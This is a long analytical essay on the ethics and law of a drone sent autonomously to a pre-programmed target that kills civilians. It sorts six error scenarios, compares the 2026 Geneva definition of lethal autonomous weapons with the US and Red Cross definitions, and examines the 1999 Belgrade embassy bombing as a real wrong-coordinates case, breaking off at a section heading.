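# The drone-strike thought experiment: a pre-programmed target, autonomous execution, and who is responsible when civilians are killed

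## The hypothetical strike and the terms it needs

The drone-strike thought experiment is a hypothetical case in the ethics and law of war. Before take-off, people choose a particular place or object and program it into a military drone as a fixed target. The drone flies there with no one controlling it, attacks, and kills civilians. The main questions are whether the error lies in what people programmed or in what the machine did by itself, and who is responsible for the deaths. The case also raises the question of whether "autonomous" is a good word for distinguishing one class of weapons.

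The classification question belongs to a long dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A machine of roughly this sort, the US Navy's Phalanx, entered service in 1980, as Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It is a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, Davey (2016) imagines a robot that a country sends against an enemy force. On arrival it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and it kills dozens before the generals stop it. Unlike that robot, which picks its own victims, the drone seems to pick nothing. It does have autonomous execution, meaning that it carries out a task without human control while the task runs, regardless of who chose the target.

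### From intelligence to impact

Suppose an army believes its enemy keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. In early March its analysts gather satellite images and intercepted calls about the building. On 20 March a commander, with a lawyer's advice, approves it as a target. On 2 April a technician loads the coordinates into a drone. A crew launches it at one in the morning and has nothing more to do, because the drone has no radio link. It flies for ninety minutes on its own navigation. On the final approach it steers to the stored position, and in some versions of the case a camera also compares the view below with a stored picture. It dives, and the warhead explodes. By daylight rescuers have found eleven dead civilians.

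Real armies divide the first half of this story into many more steps. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, the commander first gives guidance. Staff then find and describe candidate targets, check how accurate and current the intelligence is, and review whether each candidate is a military objective, meaning an object or person that the law of war allows forces to attack. They rank the targets that pass and send an approved list to the units that will strike. The US cycle described by the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise runs from objectives through target development and an analysis of capabilities to a commander's decision. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction for its targeting units, includes both measuring the target's coordinates and estimating the harm to civilians in target development. So the number that the technician types in the story comes from someone's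 measurement, and it can be wrong before anyone touches the drone.

Months can pass between choosing a target and striking it. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that Israeli systems "bank" targets ahead of a conflict, in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. Such software is a decision-support system, which helps people find or choose targets but applies no force itself. If the system proposes a target and a person approves it before launch, it is still a fixed target, though the person may have done very little choosing. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional attack built from technologies now in use, an analyst has three minutes to check a program's classification of a man as a member of the enemy, and skips part of the evidence. Reported checks are sometimes quicker. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative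 and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a source who told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender system had marked.

Just before an attack, the NATO procedure also requires operators to obtain positive identification, which means establishing that the object in front of them is the target on the list. The hypothetical removes this step, since nobody is there to carry it out. The drone's camera can do part of it by matching the roof, but it cannot show whether the rockets are still inside or who is asleep next to them.

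The importance of having a person at the trigger is debatable. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, doubts that this removes the danger to civilians, citing a helicopter crew that fired on a convoy carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack. It found moving critical tasks earlier in the process more promising, as the international force in Afghanistan did from 2009. This is a fair argument for careful planning, but it doesn't address events that occur after planning ends, as they could during an unattended ninety-minute flight.

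### What it means to program a target

The phrase "they programmed the target" can mean three things. People may give the weapon coordinates, as they do with many cruise missiles and satellite-guided bombs, and it goes to that point regardless of what is there. Or they may give it a description of one particular object, which its sensors detect on the way in. For example, a missile fired at a specific air-defence radar homes in on that radar's emissions. Or they may give it a target category, meaning a kind of object such as enemy radars, and an area to search, and leave the weapon to find an object of that kind.

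A target is fixed only if it is specified by coordinates or as a particular object. If it is specified as a category, no one has chosen before launch the specific thing the weapon hits. The line between a particular object and a category can blur. Sari observes that this happens with a homing missile when its operators widen the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area. It can also happen by accident, because "the warehouse with the grey roof" describes a single object only while there is just one grey-roofed warehouse within the camera's range.

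"Programming" also covers two jobs that different people do, often years apart. Engineers write the navigation and recognition software, and military staff enter the target. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, separates programmers from users for this reason, and notes a tendency in cases about self-driving cars to look for responsibility among users rather than programmers. From here on, a programming error is a mistake in anything people gave the weapon: its software, its settings or its target data, meaning the coordinates, images and intelligence used to choose and describe the target. An execution error is a departure, during flight or attack, from what the weapon was instructed or designed to do.

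### Six ways for the civilians to die

The bare story leaves the cause of the eleven deaths open. Six variants fill it in.

- *Wrong entry.* People choose the right target and give the drone the wrong data. The technician swaps two digits, and the drone flies perfectly to an apartment block four hundred metres from the warehouse.
- *Stale data.* The drone receives exactly what the commander approved, but the world has changed. The enemy moved its rockets out in the last week of March, after the approval, and families who lost their homes now sleep in the warehouse.
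- *Late arrival of civilians.* At launch the warehouse is full of rockets and nobody is near it. While the drone is in the air a bus breaks down on the road outside, and the passengers shelter against the wall.
- *Navigation failure.* The instructions are right and the drone does not follow them. Enemy jamming corrupts its estimate of its own position, and it dives on a farmhouse.
- *Onboard misidentification.* The drone reaches the right district, where its camera software matches the stored picture to the wrong building. It hits a bakery with a similar roof.
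- *Expected deaths.* Everything goes to plan. The planners knew that a caretaker's family lived in the yard, estimated that the blast would kill them, and judged the rockets worth it.

Several of these have close counterparts in strikes that people controlled. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, examines more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The paper includes a clear example of stale data. In March 2017 the US-led coalition struck four sites in Tabqa, Syria. It classed one as a headquarters on the basis of a single report that was almost six months old. The files on a supposed weapons factory were ten and twenty-eight months old and recorded that the place had been a bakery. A military review later accepted that the strikes on two supposed headquarters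 had killed ten civilians.

More than half of the cases that the military accepted as credible also involved someone entering the target area between a weapon's release and its impact, though these cases accounted for only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. The first figure probably makes the planning look better than it was, because late arrivals are the deaths a military can most easily detect by itself. A camera trained on the target records a man who walks into the frame, but not a family that was indoors all along.

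Neither "programming error" nor "execution error" describes a late arrival, because the instructions were sound when people gave them and the drone followed them. The terms don't describe expected deaths either, since the planners foresaw the outcome and the machine produced it. Such an attack can be lawful. The law of war forbids incidental harm, which is harm to civilians from an attack aimed at a military objective, only when it is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* states that commanders may be certain that civilians will die and still lawfully launch the strike. Civilian deaths are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a person or machine made an error. The absence of an error also doesn't settle whether the strike was right, since the planners may have weighed the family's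 lives too lightly.

Hathaway and Khan found that governments often use the word "mistake" to play down the failures behind a strike, and they argue that a mistake can still be a war crime. One of their cases shows how little can separate expected deaths from deaths caused by a bad estimate. In March 2016, coalition planners watched ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in west Mosul. They classed the children as passing through and concluded that bombing at night would reduce the danger. One participant objected that the children probably lived there. The strike went ahead, and New York Times reporters later counted 21 dead civilians from one family. If the planners had accepted the objection and bombed anyway, the deaths would have been expected. Instead, they acted on a false belief about who lived at the target, which is an error in target data.

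### Two test questions

Two questions help to sort any such case.

1. Would a flawless flight on the same instructions have killed these people?
2. Would correct instructions, with the same flight, have spared them?

"The same flight" has to mean the same performance, with the same navigation, sensors and faults, rather than the same route. Otherwise the second question is trivial, because a drone that follows the same route hits the same people.

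| Variant | Would a flawless flight have killed them? | Would correct instructions have spared them? | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Yes | Yes | Programming |
| Stale data | Yes | Yes, if "correct" means true on the day | Programming, on that reading |
| Late arrival | Yes | No | Neither |
| Navigation failure | No | No | Execution |
| Onboard misidentification | No | Depends on why the match failed | Execution, and sometimes programming too |
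| Expected deaths | Yes | No | Neither |

The wrong-entry and navigation-failure cases have clear answers. With stale data, the answer to the second question depends on what "correct" means. If correct instructions are the ones the commander approved, the drone already had them and the answer is no. If they are the ones that fitted the facts on 3 April, the answer is yes, and the correct instruction was to leave the drone on the ground. The second reading is better because it puts the fault where it arose, with the people who let the file go out of date.

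A civilian's late arrival falls outside both kinds of error only if nobody could have foreseen it. If workers turn up at the warehouse every morning at seven and the drone arrives at ten past, the launch time was badly chosen and the case is a programming error. The military's own reviewers have struggled with this. After a strike on a man at a funeral in Mosul killed two civilians, reviewers concluded, in an assessment that Hathaway and Khan cite, that no one could have predicted the civilians' presence with reasonable certainty. They then recommended an extra surveillance aircraft to watch for people entering the area. Whether leaving out a precaution counts as an error depends on what the planners owed to the people below, which cannot be determined by examining the drone's flight and instructions.

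Onboard misidentification is the hardest row to classify. If the drone killed the people in the bakery because the stored picture was blurred, the fault lies in the target data. If the picture was good but a lens iced over, the fault lies in the flight. But the most likely cause is the recognition software. A defect there is a programming error, because people supplied the software, and also an execution error, because the drone struck a building that no one told it to hit.

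The two questions can also produce a combination of answers that is not in the table. Suppose the technician's slip moves the aim point two hundred metres west and a navigation fault carries the drone another two hundred metres the same way, on to the apartment block. Either a flawless flight or correct instructions would have spared the residents, because neither fault alone would have brought the drone to the block. In other cases, either fault alone would be enough. If the wrong coordinates point at the block and a jammed drone would have drifted there whatever its orders, the answers are yes and no, the same as for a late arrival, even though two things went wrong. Anyone who gets that pair of answers still has to check for faults before concluding that there were none.

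Human and machine errors are often mixed in this way in real strikes. In October 2015 a crewed US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed forty-two staff and patients. According to *A Dichotomic Lens of Military Value and Accountability* (2021), the aircraft left early, without the list of protected buildings, and its video feed failed. Missile fire forced it off course, and when it returned, the coordinates led the crew to an empty field. Either a wrong entry or a navigation failure could have caused this, and the two test questions don't help until someone finds out which it was. Bo argues that we should stop sorting errors into human and machine because each kind feeds the other in such chains. That goes too far for the hypothetical, where at least two variants are easy to classify, but it is a good warning against expecting one culprit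 per strike.

### Autonomy, responsibility and the criterion

Saying that the drone acted "by itself" may mean only that no one was steering it. Engineers use "autonomous" in this sense, called technical autonomy, which Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes as a matter of degree, relative to human control. Philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, moral autonomy, for a being that chooses its own ends and can answer for them. In Müller's account, responsibility requires moral autonomy, and a machine can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility. Spiegel's *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that some philosophers complain that the engineers' usage confuses autonomy with automatic movement. Spiegel thinks learning systems blur that boundary, but finds no evidence of any AI that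 is autonomous in the sense of being responsible. The drone in the hypothetical is nowhere near the boundary, since it has only technical autonomy, and only for ninety minutes.

"Responsible" can have a causal, moral or legal sense. Anything that helped cause the deaths is causally responsible, which can include the technician, the jamming and the drone. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on how commanders could be accountable for autonomous weapons, says this requires at least autonomy, knowledge, the capability to decide and the ability to foresee the consequences reasonably well. Legal responsibility is whatever a body of law assigns to a person or state.

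A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Heller (2023), a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons against several common objections, gives the example of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is part of the cause, but he is not criminally responsible if he had no suspicion that it might fail. People can also be blameworthy for deaths they did not intend. *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* argues that many accidental killings reflect a relative disregard for the safety of civilians, and that this disregard is enough to make both individuals and the US military blameworthy. On that view, the technician who swapped two digits may have a better excuse than the office that never required a second person to check them. The drone is only causally responsible, which is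 why some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

Under the autonomy criterion, a weapon is autonomous if the machine, not a person, selects and engages the target. The criterion concerns only technical autonomy, and only in certain functions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) points out that a weapon may navigate by itself, or guide itself through the last seconds of an attack, without being autonomous throughout.

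Scholars who share the criterion still disagree about fixed targets. Heller lists Russia's Lancet drones among weapons with a fully autonomous mode, describing them as circling a set area and then engaging a preselected target without human intervention. Sari holds that a system sent against a single preselected target at a known location does not select its target, even if it uses sensors to improve its aim, because it never chooses between alternatives. The drone that flew to the warehouse is therefore an autonomous weapon by Heller's account but closer to a cruise missile by Sari's.

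## The definition agreed in Geneva in 2026, applied to a fixed target

Governments have argued over the same question that divides Heller and Sari. They negotiated in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN committee. On the most natural reading of that report, a drone sent to a warehouse that people picked out is not a lethal autonomous weapon, even if nobody can call it back. How clearly the drone falls outside the definition depends on what its camera does and on a few disputed words.

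### What the experts adopted

The definition, which the group called a working characterization, is in paragraph 25. Sari sets out its opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with technological components, all "operating together". As a whole, the system must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly results, and of doing this without a human operator stepping in.

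Three sub-paragraphs qualify the sentence. Sub-paragraph (b) keeps a weapon in the class even when a particular use of it kills nobody. Under (c), the characterization is only descriptive, and states may come to a different understanding later. Only (a) matters for the warehouse, because it concerns who chooses the target. The June draft of (a) excluded a system from the class if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets, but not if they set only the parameters of a target.

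Delegates argued over that exclusion into the final week. Hours before the adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood "specific group of targets", according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The phrase refers to a group determined by the people behind the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. But a system that itself works out which objects in a category to attack falls within the defined class.

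The drone that flies to the warehouse therefore falls outside the definition. If the same drone takes off the next night with orders to find and hit enemy radars somewhere in a valley, it falls inside. This fits awkwardly with the definition's opening sentence, which is about what a machine can do, not how it is used on a given night. The Chair himself stressed that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The two parts of the definition are compatible if a machine's capability brings it within the definition and a human choice of target excludes a particular use. On that reading, nobody can classify the drone by inspection alone, because they also need to know whether a human chose the target.

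### The argument over the exclusion

In the debate of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. It objected that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and further the weapon operates, as happens when data goes stale or civilians arrive late. As a remedy, Brazil had proposed applying the exclusion only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack.

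Other delegations tried to soften or remove the condition the next day, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel said the important question is who determines the target, and that a human has already made the critical judgement by then. China pointed out that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. Requiring them to know it would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the class. Singapore thought nobody can "determine" the weather or an enemy's next move, and suggested that planners take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. The Chair's explanation on 4 September covered who determines the targets but not timing.

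Israel has the better argument about the definition, although Ireland is right about the danger. A six-month-old file is just as misleading when a pilot drops the bomb, as the strikes on Tabqa showed. Delay makes an attack riskier without making the weapon more autonomous, so a rule about delay should cover every weapon launched on old information. But if the definition leaves out delay, a text on autonomous weapons may not address a ninety-minute unattended flight. New Zealand saw this problem and asked the group to read the exclusion narrowly, without implying that excluded systems escape safeguards that would otherwise apply.

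Delegates also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", because a machine could pick out individuals within "a specific group". Norway took the exclusion to cover one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a group that belongs together in space and time, like a convoy of tanks on a particular road. Nobody has to single out each tank. If a bus of refugees has joined the convoy by the time the weapon arrives, software will determine whether the bus is hit, but the weapon is still outside the class because people chose the convoy.

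Norway took a narrower view of what counts as a specific group. It held that three known combatants in different parts of a battlefield would not qualify, even if the operator had chosen each of them. The Chair's wording is the better test here because it does not require targets to be close together. If people have chosen all three targets, it is hard to see why the distance between them should make the weapon autonomous.

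### "Identify", "select" and the word between them

The experts took seven years to settle whether "and" or "or" should join the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". Their 2019 report referred to autonomous functions in the identification, selection *or* engagement of a target as a characteristic of the weapons that concerned them. Drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 had "identify and/or select, and engage". By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage", and the adopted report keeps all three verbs. In October 2025, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements and thought the group might not reach consensus.

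The connecting words matter because weapons differ in which parts of the task they perform. The table shows how each wording applies without the exclusion for targets that people determined, assuming that "select" means "choose between alternatives".

| Wording | Drone that flies to coordinates | Drone that checks one building against a picture | Drone that hunts for radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, selection or engagement (2019) | In, if diving on a stored point is engagement | In | In |
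| Identify and/or select, and engage (2024–25) | Out | In | In |
| Identify, select, and engage (2025–26) | Out | Out | In |

The drafting changed the result in the middle column. A drone whose camera confirms a grey roof identifies something, in a modest sense, but has nothing to choose between. That was enough to make it autonomous under the "and/or" wording, but not once the drafters required all three functions.

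All of this depends on what "select" means, which the states never agreed on. Sari distinguishes two readings. On the first, selection includes both the operator's choice of a category, such as enemy radars, and the machine's discovery of a particular radar. On the second, it includes only what the machine does. Taken literally, the first reading would leave the class empty, because people always choose the category and so no existing weapon would select a target without human intervention. The second reading avoids this, but Sari objects that it does so by ignoring what the humans contributed.

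Sari proposes focusing less on the connecting words and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. On this view, weapons range from those sent to a single target that people selected and checked before launch to those that must find members of a category themselves. Even at the far end, Sari expects the machine to handle only the last part of selection, matching what its sensors detect against a profile that people wrote, because a drone carries far less computing power than a headquarters has.

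An example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* shows the difference between specifying a particular target and specifying a category. People may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In the warehouse story, people had a particular building in mind and could examine it before launch. With a category, someone or something still has to judge after launch whether an object belongs to it, which bears on the legal duty to verify targets.

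### The American and Red Cross definitions

The Geneva wording derives from a US policy. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, the most common definition of autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. Under the 2012 text, a weapon was autonomous if it could select and engage targets after activation with no further action by a "human operator". The department dropped the word "human" when it reissued the directive in January 2023, but this changed little because the directive defines an operator as a person. Sari and other scholars writing in the second half of 2026 still use the 2023 version.

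Unlike the Geneva text, the directive has a category for the warehouse drone, semi-autonomous weapons. The definition Sari quotes covers weapons "intended" to attack only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. In the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the directive applies to the design, testing and use of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A state that adopted the Geneva exclusion without a similar second category might have no rule for the warehouse drone, though it would have one for the drone that hunts radars.

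The word "intended" also makes the American test for a semi-autonomous weapon depend on what people mean it to do, while the Geneva text starts from what it can do. At the last session, Israel wanted the text to refer to components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, which would have tied them to those functions. Most of the delegations that spoke on the point preferred "can", and Ireland warned that a reference to design would open another loophole. Its concern is reasonable, because a manufacturer could then take a weapon out of the class by stating a different purpose in its marketing.

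The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a shorter definition. Sari quotes the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which says that autonomous weapons "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. This definition does not mention identification or loss of life, and it has no separate exclusion for targets that people determined, so only the word "select" can exclude the warehouse drone.

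The ICRC nevertheless supported the Geneva draft. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described paragraph 25 as workable and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC also asked for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second addition is needed because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again before the weapon strikes.

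The warehouse is a target of this less stable kind because it is military only while the enemy keeps rockets in it. The proposed rule would therefore stop an army from sending an autonomous weapon to look for rocket warehouses. It would not stop the army from sending the drone in the hypothetical, which is outside the class. Yet the families in the stale-data variant die because the building changed status in the way the ICRC describes. Having a human choose the target protects civilians from this risk only if someone checks the building again shortly before the strike.

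### Too broad, or too demanding?

Some philosophers think these definitions are far too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American and Red Cross approach the "standard view" and note that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars, all of which have existed for decades. Taken literally, it also covers combat dogs and individual soldiers, who can select and engage targets on their own. The Geneva wording probably excludes soldiers, because it requires a combination of weapons and technological components.

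Lundgren and Wood object more specifically to the Geneva text because many systems built only to attack equipment are still "capable of" engaging it in a way that kills. For example, if an interceptor destroys a missile over a town, the debris can kill someone below. They see this as a reason to think the definition is far too broad. That breadth is less clearly a fault if the aim is to protect civilians, who are no safer just because the machine is aiming at an object. The strike in the warehouse story also targets a building and kills bystanders.

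The breadth objection is also hard to reconcile with another of their requirements, that a definition should not guarantee that no such weapons exist yet. They criticise Britain for using a definition of this kind. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction, and then announced that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It later softened the definition. If such narrow definitions are suspect, that counts in favour of a definition that includes a weapon from 1980.

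Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's definition is stricter than the standard view but looser than the one the British ministry used. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states, without another agent's direct intervention, to achieve a goal in a changing environment. It may also be able to change its own rules of operation. To count as one, it must be able to identify, select or attack a target without another agent intervening, and people must deploy it to exert physical force.

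Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that make learning during use a necessary part of autonomy. They argue that nobody could adequately test a weapon that might alter its own program, so such a definition would settle in advance that autonomous weapons are unacceptable. This objection doesn't apply to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which makes a weapon's ability to change its own rules optional, but their minimum condition is too easy to meet. A drone that revises its estimate of its position and corrects for wind is changing its internal states in pursuit of a goal, and because their list of functions is joined by "or", attacking alone is enough. Their definition is more demanding than the Geneva text, yet read literally it covers the fixed-target drone that the Geneva text excludes, as well as many cruise missiles.

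Lundgren and Wood prefer a plain base definition to which people add terms for the particular weapon and purpose. This suits the hypothetical well, because "a drone with no radio link, sent to one building that people chose, with image matching on the final approach" gives a commander or a court much more information than "autonomous" or "not autonomous" does. But a treaty still has to specify which weapons its rules cover, and that requires a yes or no for each weapon.

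### The six variants

The table applies three of the definitions to the six variants from the opening section. The Geneva column follows the Chair's explanation of the exclusion.

| Variant | What led the drone to the place it hit | US directive | Red Cross definition | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | A typing slip | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Stale data | The approved order | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
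| Late arrival | The approved order | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Navigation failure | Jamming | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Onboard misidentification | Recognition software | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous if the software chose among buildings | Outside |
| Expected deaths | The approved order | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |

Five of the rows are the same, although they cover programming errors, an execution error and deaths that involved no error. The definitions classify weapons by how someone or something chooses the target, so they cannot be used to identify what went wrong. They also conflict with Heller's usage, since the Geneva exclusion would leave out a Lancet sent against a preselected target.

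Onboard misidentification is the only variant in which the drone might seem to become an autonomous weapon during the flight, because people sent it to the warehouse and software sent it to the bakery. Whether it selected a target depends on how the software works. On Sari's account, selection requires several candidates, criteria for comparing them and a decision to prefer some over others. A drone does not select if it only compares the building at the stored coordinates with the picture and breaks off when the match is poor. But if it photographs the whole district, scores every roof against the picture and dives on the best match, it selects on every flight, including those when it hits the warehouse.

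Whether the Geneva exclusion still applies at that moment is better judged by what people had determined when they launched the drone. One could argue that the exclusion lapses because nobody determined that the bakery was a target, but nobody determined that the apartment block or the farmhouse was a target either, and in those variants no machine chose between buildings. If the exclusion lapsed whenever a weapon hit the wrong thing, the weapon's classification would depend on what it hit, and an army could not know before launch which rules applied.

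The word "capable" raises a similar problem with malfunctions, because a jammed drone is, in a loose sense, capable of hitting a farmhouse. If capability means what a machine can do when it works, a navigation failure does not make a drone autonomous. This answer is less convincing for recognition software, since a program that gives the bakery the highest score may be running exactly as its engineers wrote it. Only the human choice of the warehouse, then, keeps the drone that scores every roof out of the Geneva class. That is a weak reason to treat it like a cruise missile that only follows coordinates, because its software can pick out a building that no person considered.

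The choice of the warehouse may have involved little human judgment. Sari notes that earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which tied them closely to the weapon. The Chair thought the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it because the phrase could describe a loose network in which one sensor finds a candidate, a program assesses it and a weapon elsewhere attacks. On that reading, a decision-support system could become part of an autonomous weapon. If software proposes the warehouse and sends its coordinates straight to the drone, the two together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even though the drone by itself only follows coordinates.

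A person who approves the proposal breaks that chain, at least formally. But the exclusion requires people to *determine* the target, and someone who spends twenty seconds on a name or a building probably has not done that. The Chair's explanation sets no minimum for time or thought, so a state could try to keep its weapons outside the class by having someone quickly approve each target the software proposes.

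### The November decision

The report was meant to prepare for the convention's review conference in November 2026, where many states hoped to begin negotiating a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian. An overwhelming majority had wanted a treaty mandate, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for negotiations within a year. The convention works by consensus, so one objector could block the mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*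 (2026) attributes the failure to the United States as well as Russia.

The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the experts will continue drafting until 2028, and that the conference left them to recommend whether the result should be binding.

The definition also remains open. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 was descriptive and that the report created no new legal obligations. Ireland and Brazil can therefore ask again how long a human choice of target remains valid, and Bangladesh can ask again whether people must choose each target in a group, but any state can block an answer it opposes.

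## Belgrade, 1999: guided bombs and the wrong building

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, a US bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Under the Geneva text, the bombs are not autonomous weapons, because people chose the building. The strike is a real case of the wrong-entry variant, because the bombs worked as designed but were given the wrong coordinates. The US government later explained in detail where those coordinates came from.

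NATO had been bombing Yugoslavia since late March to stop the country's forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The campaign had lasted longer than its planners hoped, and they wanted more targets. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director George Tenet (1999) told the House intelligence committee that the agency normally advised on which kinds of target mattered. This time it assembled a complete target file, with coordinates, for the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. According to Dumbaugh's (2000) report for Congress, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, this was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign.

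### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA knew that the directorate was at 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer looked for the building on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked it. A US under secretary of state, Thomas Pickering, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, later described to Chinese officials how the CIA then estimated its position:

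1. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three buildings with known addresses: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
2. The officer drew parallel lines from these addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer assumed that the house numbers there matched those on the parallel streets, and worked out where number 2 should be.

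This method works only if parallel streets are numbered the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides and in the same sequence, even where a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong. The building the officer took for number 2 was the Chinese embassy, on a side street about 300 metres from the real directorate.

Tenet called the techniques "intersection" and "resection". The US military teaches them for finding the approximate position of something distant or out of reach. An approximate position is good enough for a soldier who will see the object before acting, but a satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates it is given, so any error in the estimate shifts where it lands. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told the same hearing that the danger also depends on the target. Few things look like an oil refinery, so its location is much less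 doubtful than that of an office building in a city.

Coordinates also don't show how someone obtained them, so once the officer's estimate was in the file, it looked just like a surveyed position. Hamre said the Pentagon would have rejected the target file if it had described the method, and that future files would have to state the method and the analysts' confidence in the result.

### Why the checks failed

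The CIA held three meetings about the target, and nobody at any of them questioned how the officer had found it. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by FAIR, a US media-watch group, a small office that worked on the spread of weapons had proposed the target, despite having no experience of targeting or the Balkans. An analyst in that office downloaded a targeting form from a Pentagon computer and filled it in, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was. The agency's Balkan analysts followed the discussion on its internal messaging system but did not join in. The CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) explains that they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

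Staff then checked the coordinates against databases of embassies, hospitals, schools and other places that US forces were supposed to avoid. China had moved its embassy to New Belgrade in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and Pickering conceded its address was in the phone book. A US report from 1997 also gave the right address, but nobody copied it over. Tenet said the agencies built the databases to catalogue targets and gave little attention to other places.

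Consulting several databases added little protection because they had copied the same outdated entry. Reviewers at US European Command ran a similarly circular check, comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the US mapping agency had entered in a database. This comparison could not reveal a mistake in the original estimate.

Suppose five reviewers each have a nine in ten chance of noticing a bad location. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if they work independently. But if they all rely on the same record, they will all miss it whenever that record is wrong, so the last four reviewers add no protection.

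The reviewers considered the target's military value and the danger to people nearby. They scheduled the attack for midnight because an athletic facility close to the aim point would be empty then. But the approval process did not normally include checking the coordinates. Tenet told the committee that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

One CIA officer doubted the location. His job had nothing to do with the target, but he remembered reading that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the military headquarters in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he left for a training course before passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He reached a different officer in Naples, but the bomber was already on its way. The officers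 in Naples later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target.

Hamre said that officers at the headquarters had the authority to stop a strike, and that officers had used such powers several times during the campaign. Unlike the crew in the hypothetical, the headquarters officers could have stopped the attack after take-off, but the doubt never reached them in a form they recognised as a reason to stop it.

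### Accurate bombs at the wrong address

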